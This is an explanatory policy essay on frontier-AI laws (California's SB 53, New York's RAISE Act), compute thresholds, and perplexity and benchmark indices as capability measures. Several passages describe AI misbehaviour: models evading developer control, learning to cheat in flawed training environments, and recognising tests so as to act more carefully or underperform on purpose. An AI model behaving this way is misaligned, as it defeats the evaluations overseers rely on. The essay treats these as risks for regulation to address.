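SB 53 does not address either of Newsom's objections. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its coverage does not depend on where a company deploys them. The biggest change was in how demanding the duties are.

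### The scope of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) informed SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law's approach as letting companies design their own precautions while giving the government ways to check their claims. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its scope test has four steps:

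1. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinctive tasks, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
2. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other material changes by the developer.
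3. A frontier developer has trained such a model or started to. Under the wording in California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must have used that much compute itself, or intend to.
4. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The first step probably excludes models trained only on DNA, regardless of training compute, whereas Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for such models.

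Lawmakers had considered a wider scope. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test to $500 million, and replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the scope with yearly recommendations.

New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same test. The legislature's 2025 version required both 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 adopted California's definition of a frontier model and defined "large" developers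 by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since enacted a third frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
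|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Other main condition | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
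| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the cost of training compute | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and handles risks from its internal use of them. It must also send the state regular summaries of those internal risks. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the report's contents, including the release date, supported languages, restrictions and intended uses.

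The list of intended uses could matter outside frontier law. If a developer wrote that its model was meant to help people with depression, the FDA could cite the report as evidence of a medical purpose. Developers who get careful legal advice will presumably describe intended uses more vaguely to avoid this.

### Why emotional harm is outside both laws

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines by both the size of the harm and its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, as the National Law Review explains. The frontier model must also contribute in one of three ways:

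- By giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- By carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- By evading the control of its developer or user.

Adam Raine's death fits neither part of the definition. Even if a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides, they would hardly count as a single incident, because they would happen in separate conversations over months. A model that gave bad therapy to a million anxious people would not meet the definition either.

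The duty to report incidents doesn't fill this gap. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A chatbot can encourage a user's delusions while its developer has full control of it, so the duty may not apply.

New York's law has the same focus. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts it with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Both states appear to have left companion chatbots out of their frontier laws deliberately, since they regulate them separately. Newsom signed SB 243, California's companion law, two weeks after SB 53. A legislature that passed only a frontier law would not have addressed the risks to teenagers who confide in ChatGPT.

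### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model uses two numbers, its parameters and the tokens (word fragments) in its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires for each parameter and token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

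| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| An invented larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, more than the Llama model, but uses only 37 billion per token. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to its training compute. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the training program adjusts a model according to which of its many attempted answers succeed. SB 53 counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, so a developer has to add them to the total.

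Another method calculates training compute from the hardware. If a developer uses 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they do 4 × 10^19 per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the training run would cost about $140 million.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for this kind of rule in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At the time, models trained with more compute were fairly reliably more capable, and more capable models could plausibly do more harm. A developer can calculate the training compute before training begins, which gives a regulator time to act, and an outsider with access to the hardware records can check the figure. The threshold also automatically exempts most startups and universities, because few can spend $140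 million on one training run.

Compute was proposed as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's capabilities would then help determine which precautions it needed. SB 53 uses the filter without the second stage, so a model that passes every safety test is still a frontier model. Relying on compute alone is easier to defend in a law that mainly requires developers to publish documents than it would be in a ban.

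California's legislature shares many of Heim and Koessler's preferences. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to prefer tests that are simple, that a company can apply early, and that outsiders can verify.

Training compute has turned out to be hard to verify despite the simple formula, because leading companies rarely publish their parameter and token counts, leaving outsiders to guess. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator with the power to demand records could get the right number, but a journalist or rival can't easily tell when a company's figure is wrong.

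### Capable models below the threshold

A more serious objection is that training compute is an unreliable measure of capability. Algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some of them advanced the frontier. California's definition of a frontier model therefore excludes some of the most capable models of the year.

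*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, so its counting method doesn't explain the gap. One commenter points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that the strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more than 10^26 operations.

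Algorithmic progress will probably widen the gap. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, reaching the same capability two years later takes about 1/36 of the compute. A model that required 10^26 operations to train in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, would require about 2.8 × 10^24 in January 2028. That is below even the EU's threshold and only about three times the compute used to train the coach app's model.

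The estimate is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. If efficiency only tripled each year, the figure for January 2028 would be about 1.1 × 10^25, still only about a ninth of the threshold. The level of capability at which the law applies therefore rises every year without legislators voting to raise it.

The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of scope creep, because cheaper computing and heavy investment could bring more and more developers above the 10^26 threshold. Even as more models cross the threshold, those below it may become as capable as the previous year's best.

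How much this matters depends on the danger. A law aimed at unexpected abilities in the most advanced models can reasonably focus on those models, although it would need a threshold that catches them. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, a model with that ability doesn't become safer when it becomes cheaper to train. Society may build better defenses in the meantime, but the law doesn't ensure that it will.

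### Do SB 53's other provisions help?

SB 53 closes part of the gap by also placing duties on companies. A company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must protect employees who report catastrophic dangers. Anthropic has this duty if some Claude models exceeded the threshold, as Kaplan's wording suggests. But the framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports all concern frontier models, so a company could release a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without publishing a transparency report, even if that model were the best in the world. Anthropic and several rivals publish detailed safety reports voluntarily, but a company in financial trouble might stop.

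A developer whose models have all been trained with less than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53. But the California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

Counting later training only prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training a model to just below it and then adding a long course of reinforcement learning. It doesn't affect models whose total training compute, including later training, is below 10^26 operations.

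The yearly review could correct the threshold, but slowly. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and only the legislature can adopt them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the threshold itself. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors SB 53 over that bill, but argues that its value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current. Simply lowering the threshold would also have a drawback, because at 10^25 it would cover Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

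California may move beyond this narrow scope. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations call for baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They are closer to SB 1047 than to the law Newsom signed. If legislators applied standards to every developer, the compute threshold would matter mainly for any extra duties on the largest ones.

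### Regulating uses only

Some critics would drop rules on models altogether. During the debate over SB 1047, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer can't ensure that nobody uses it in a bomb, so the law should apply to the people who do.

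The comparison works well for a hiring program or a medical device, where a company chooses the use and can be held responsible for it. It works less well for a model that can give a stranger instructions for building a bomb, or that breaks out of its developer's test environment. Laws against terrorism already prohibit the worst uses, but they mostly apply after the damage is done. The developer may be the only one able to prevent that damage, by changing the model or protecting it from theft.

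A law that regulates only uses would also have to hold operators responsible for uses they don't advertise, such as therapy from a general assistant. Companion and therapy laws have struggled to do this.

### Regulating the company

In a proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would largely avoid the problem in Kaplan's figures, because a company that invents a more efficient training method would still spend heavily on researchers and experiments, and so would stay covered when its models need less compute. It would also remove the need to decide whether an updated model is a new one.

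SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly regulate by company size, but the size test is based on revenue and applies only after a company has crossed the compute threshold. A startup that raised billions from investors and sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties, though a test based on spending would cover it.

A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds something dangerous. A firm that spends $200 million a year might copy a leading developer's methods and release a model with few safeguards. Compute thresholds increasingly miss such firms too, so this is a reason to add another test rather than to prefer compute. Companies might also spread their spending among subsidiaries, though a law can add affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. A large company whose research is harmless would also have to deal with the regulator, which is tolerable if its duties depend on the risks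 it creates.

A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines several of these tests. Training compute above 10^26 is one of its measures of scale, along with a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million in yearly research spending, and 500 AI employees. A company must also control systems that meet a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

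For catastrophic risks, basing regulation on a company's characteristics, such as its research budget, seems better than using a fixed compute threshold. But this would do little for users of companion apps. Character.AI's risks come from how its characters behave, and a company with a small research budget can build characters that are just as affectionate.

### The three products under frontier laws

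Training the coach app's model took 10^24 operations, 1% of the threshold. Neither California's law nor New York's applies to it, however badly the app treats anxious people. Its operator could train the model further on therapy conversations for years without approaching the threshold.

The assistant's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, is also below the threshold, although the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its developer has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act unless it has trained, or started training, another model above the threshold. That would make it a frontier developer, but it still wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the assistant's model. It would have to publish one if it took that model over the threshold with slightly more than 7 × 10^25 further operations of reinforcement learning.

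Neither law covers the persona app's operator, and that would not change if it licensed a model trained with 10^27 operations. The operator would not be a frontier developer because it hadn't used that compute itself. The company that trained the model would have to publish its plans for preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but neither law would limit how clingy the operator could make its characters.

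## Proposals to measure capability directly

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. A law could instead rely on tests of the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies adopt limits based on such a test, and Anthropic replied with detailed objections to OpenAI's test.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards,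 and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Downes (2026), in a newsletter commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a bit overstated, because having to prove its safeguards could hold a company back for a long time, but only if somebody independent judged the proof.

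Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick for capability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

### How perplexity works

A language model predicts text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model didn't see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then calculate:

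loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. If it had assigned each token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum loss.

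Developers measure capability after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that other techniques mainly make use of it.

OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the model at 0.76. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do.

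Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as a measure of capability. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the compute figure drops but the model's perplexity stays the same. An employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

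Rapid progress would make it hard to write a specific pretraining loss into law. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, less time than many legislatures need to pass a bill. The acceleration may be partly an artifact of the small amount of test text OpenAI used, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects.

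No one knows which abilities appear at which loss. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but that phrase does not describe a danger. The score also contains no comparison with people, although OpenAI's proposal is about how far AI may exceed them.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the loss curve for Anthropic's models, from Claude 1 to its latest internal systems. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the curve's height can't be compared with that of OpenAI's, because each company uses its own test text and units. A legal limit would need a common test text and a common way of dividing it into tokens.

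Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. As evidence, he compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last column applies an invented limit that bars any model with a loss below 0.89.

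| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Barred by a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would bar GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss suggests a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

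The second drawback is that a company could game the limit while giving up almost nothing. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks developers could adjust training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. For example, a company might leave text resembling the test out of pretraining and teach the missing skills later. A limit would give companies a reason to score badly, whereas most benchmarks give them a reason to inflate their scores.

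Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on artificial tasks called environments, and if a task accidentally rewards cheating, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments. 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

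Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that index scores rose about half as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%) among open models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall. If this holds for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to them, and companies barred from improving pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Anthropic's objection that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods.

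Kaplan's case against using loss alone is convincing, although outsiders can't fully check the index scores behind it. A regulator that already receives other measurements could still learn a good deal from a sudden drop in loss, and Faisal reports that Kaplan supports sharing the data.

Kaplan would replace a single limit with measures of a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. These measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research.

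### A combined benchmark index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Kaplan's example of a general measure, uses the method from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, similar to how exam boards compare students who took different exams. A model therefore scores higher for passing a test that other strong models fail. The method makes no assumption about training compute, so efficiently trained models are not underrated.

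An index also outlasts individual benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it was trained on the answer key. A law that covered only models scoring 95% would therefore never have covered any model. With an index, testers can add harder benchmarks and keep the same scale.

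Measuring capability directly requires someone to keep writing harder benchmarks. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks lasting at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks (Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*).

A law would also have to specify whose index it used. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. A law covering models that score above 145 on Anthropic's version would cover o3 but not o1 or GPT-4.5. A developer whose model scored 147 could try to get a score below the threshold by testing it with less reasoning time, fewer attempts or no tools, so the law would need to specify those conditions too.

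The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission consider benchmark results when it designates a model. Using an index this way seems better than making it an automatic trigger, because an official can ask why a score is low, but it gives developers less certainty.

### Tests for particular dangers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a way to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which a general score doesn't show. Novices attempt a harmless simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. The difference is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker.

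A law based on such tests could keep covering a dangerous ability after it took little compute to train, which a compute threshold can't do. But it would cover only dangers that somebody had thought to test for. These tests are also much harder to run than a benchmark. Software can grade thousands of benchmark answers, while a study with novices needs volunteers, specialists to design safe substitutes for dangerous steps, and enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance.

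Measuring capability directly is an awkward way to decide which models a law covers, because a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied. It would be unreasonable to require this of every student project. Using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, would avoid most of that expense but would miss powerful models trained with little compute. Legislators could instead use a quick benchmark index as the filter and require the expensive tests only for models that score highly.

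Developers often test their own models, which is acceptable for research but a poor arrangement when a bad result triggers legal duties. A government institute or Kaplan's embedded auditors would be more independent, but they would still need access to unreleased models and a say in how the company sets up the tests. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability-based governance depends on accurate evaluations, which it considered "not on track" for that role.

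### Models that suspect a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves much as it would outside the test. This is hard to guarantee because models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use.

A model might act more carefully if it recognizes a test of conduct, and might do worse on purpose if it recognizes a test of dangerous abilities. Evidence that a model suspects a test doesn't prove that it has changed its behavior. Testers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it there.

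Perplexity is probably harder for a model to distort than other measures, because testers read the probabilities directly from the pretrained model and don't have to ask it to perform a task. However, the model's developer can easily distort perplexity.

Tests of companion chatbots have the same difficulty. A scripted conversation with a simulated suicidal teenager may look artificial, and a chatbot that handles it perfectly could still fail a real teenager after three months of daily chats. Reviewing real conversations after release avoids this problem, but it intrudes on users' privacy, and reviewers find some failures only after they have hurt someone.

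### Would these measures predict harm from companions?

GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine's parents blame for his death, has the lowest index score in Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. Its loss of about 0.90 is far above the 0.76 that OpenAI has since reached. Any limit meant to restrain the strongest models of late 2026 would allow GPT-4o. A product can raise these concerns without being near the frontier, though one disputed case can't establish how capability relates to harm.

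Perplexity would be especially uninformative here, because developers shape most of a chatbot's manner after pretraining. They could turn one pretrained model into both a reserved tutor and a clingy companion, and both would have the same pretraining loss. A benchmark index would measure the finished models, but the tutor and the companion might still get similar scores if the tests covered only mathematics, coding and factual knowledge.

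Greater capability could help or hurt. A stronger model may notice an indirect hint of suicide that a weaker one misses, but its flattery may be more persuasive. The *Science* study found excessive endorsement in all eleven leading models it tested, and OpenAI greatly improved GPT-5's handling of emotional reliance with an update. Neither result isolates the effect of capability, because the first compared models with humans and the second compared two versions of one model.

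This evidence is thin and only tentatively suggests that general capability is a poor guide to relational harm. A better study would give weak and strong models the same persona and instructions, then run long conversations with actors playing people in distress. Clinicians who didn't know which model they were reading could separately grade the crisis responses, the flattery and the quality of any therapy. If the stronger models consistently did worse, that would support using capability in companion law.

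Until then, tests of how well a system performs its role are more useful, as in the FDA's "competency" approach to medical chatbots. They work better as a requirement for products the law already covers than as a way to decide which products it covers. If a law covered only companions that failed a crisis test, every possible companion would first have to be tested, and a company whose product passed would be exempt until the product's next update.

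### The three products under direct tests

The coach app's weak model would probably fall below any limit set for frontier models. That could change if the operator switched to a newer open model trained with the same 10^24 operations but much better methods. A compute threshold would treat the two models alike, while a capability index could distinguish them. Neither would measure whether the app's advice helped anxious people.

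The assistant and the persona app would have the same perplexity because they use the same model. Their index scores would also be close if the persona app's operator had added only instructions and a memory. A test of dangerous abilities might give different results for the two, since the operator's instructions could weaken the model's refusals. A regulator would therefore have to test the persona app as well as the model it licensed.

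A crisis test could rank the three products quite differently. The coach app might do best if clinicians had trained its small model to recognize danger and hand the user over to a human. The persona app might do worst if its character stayed affectionate and in role when a user mentioned suicide, even if the assistant, which uses the same model, answered well.
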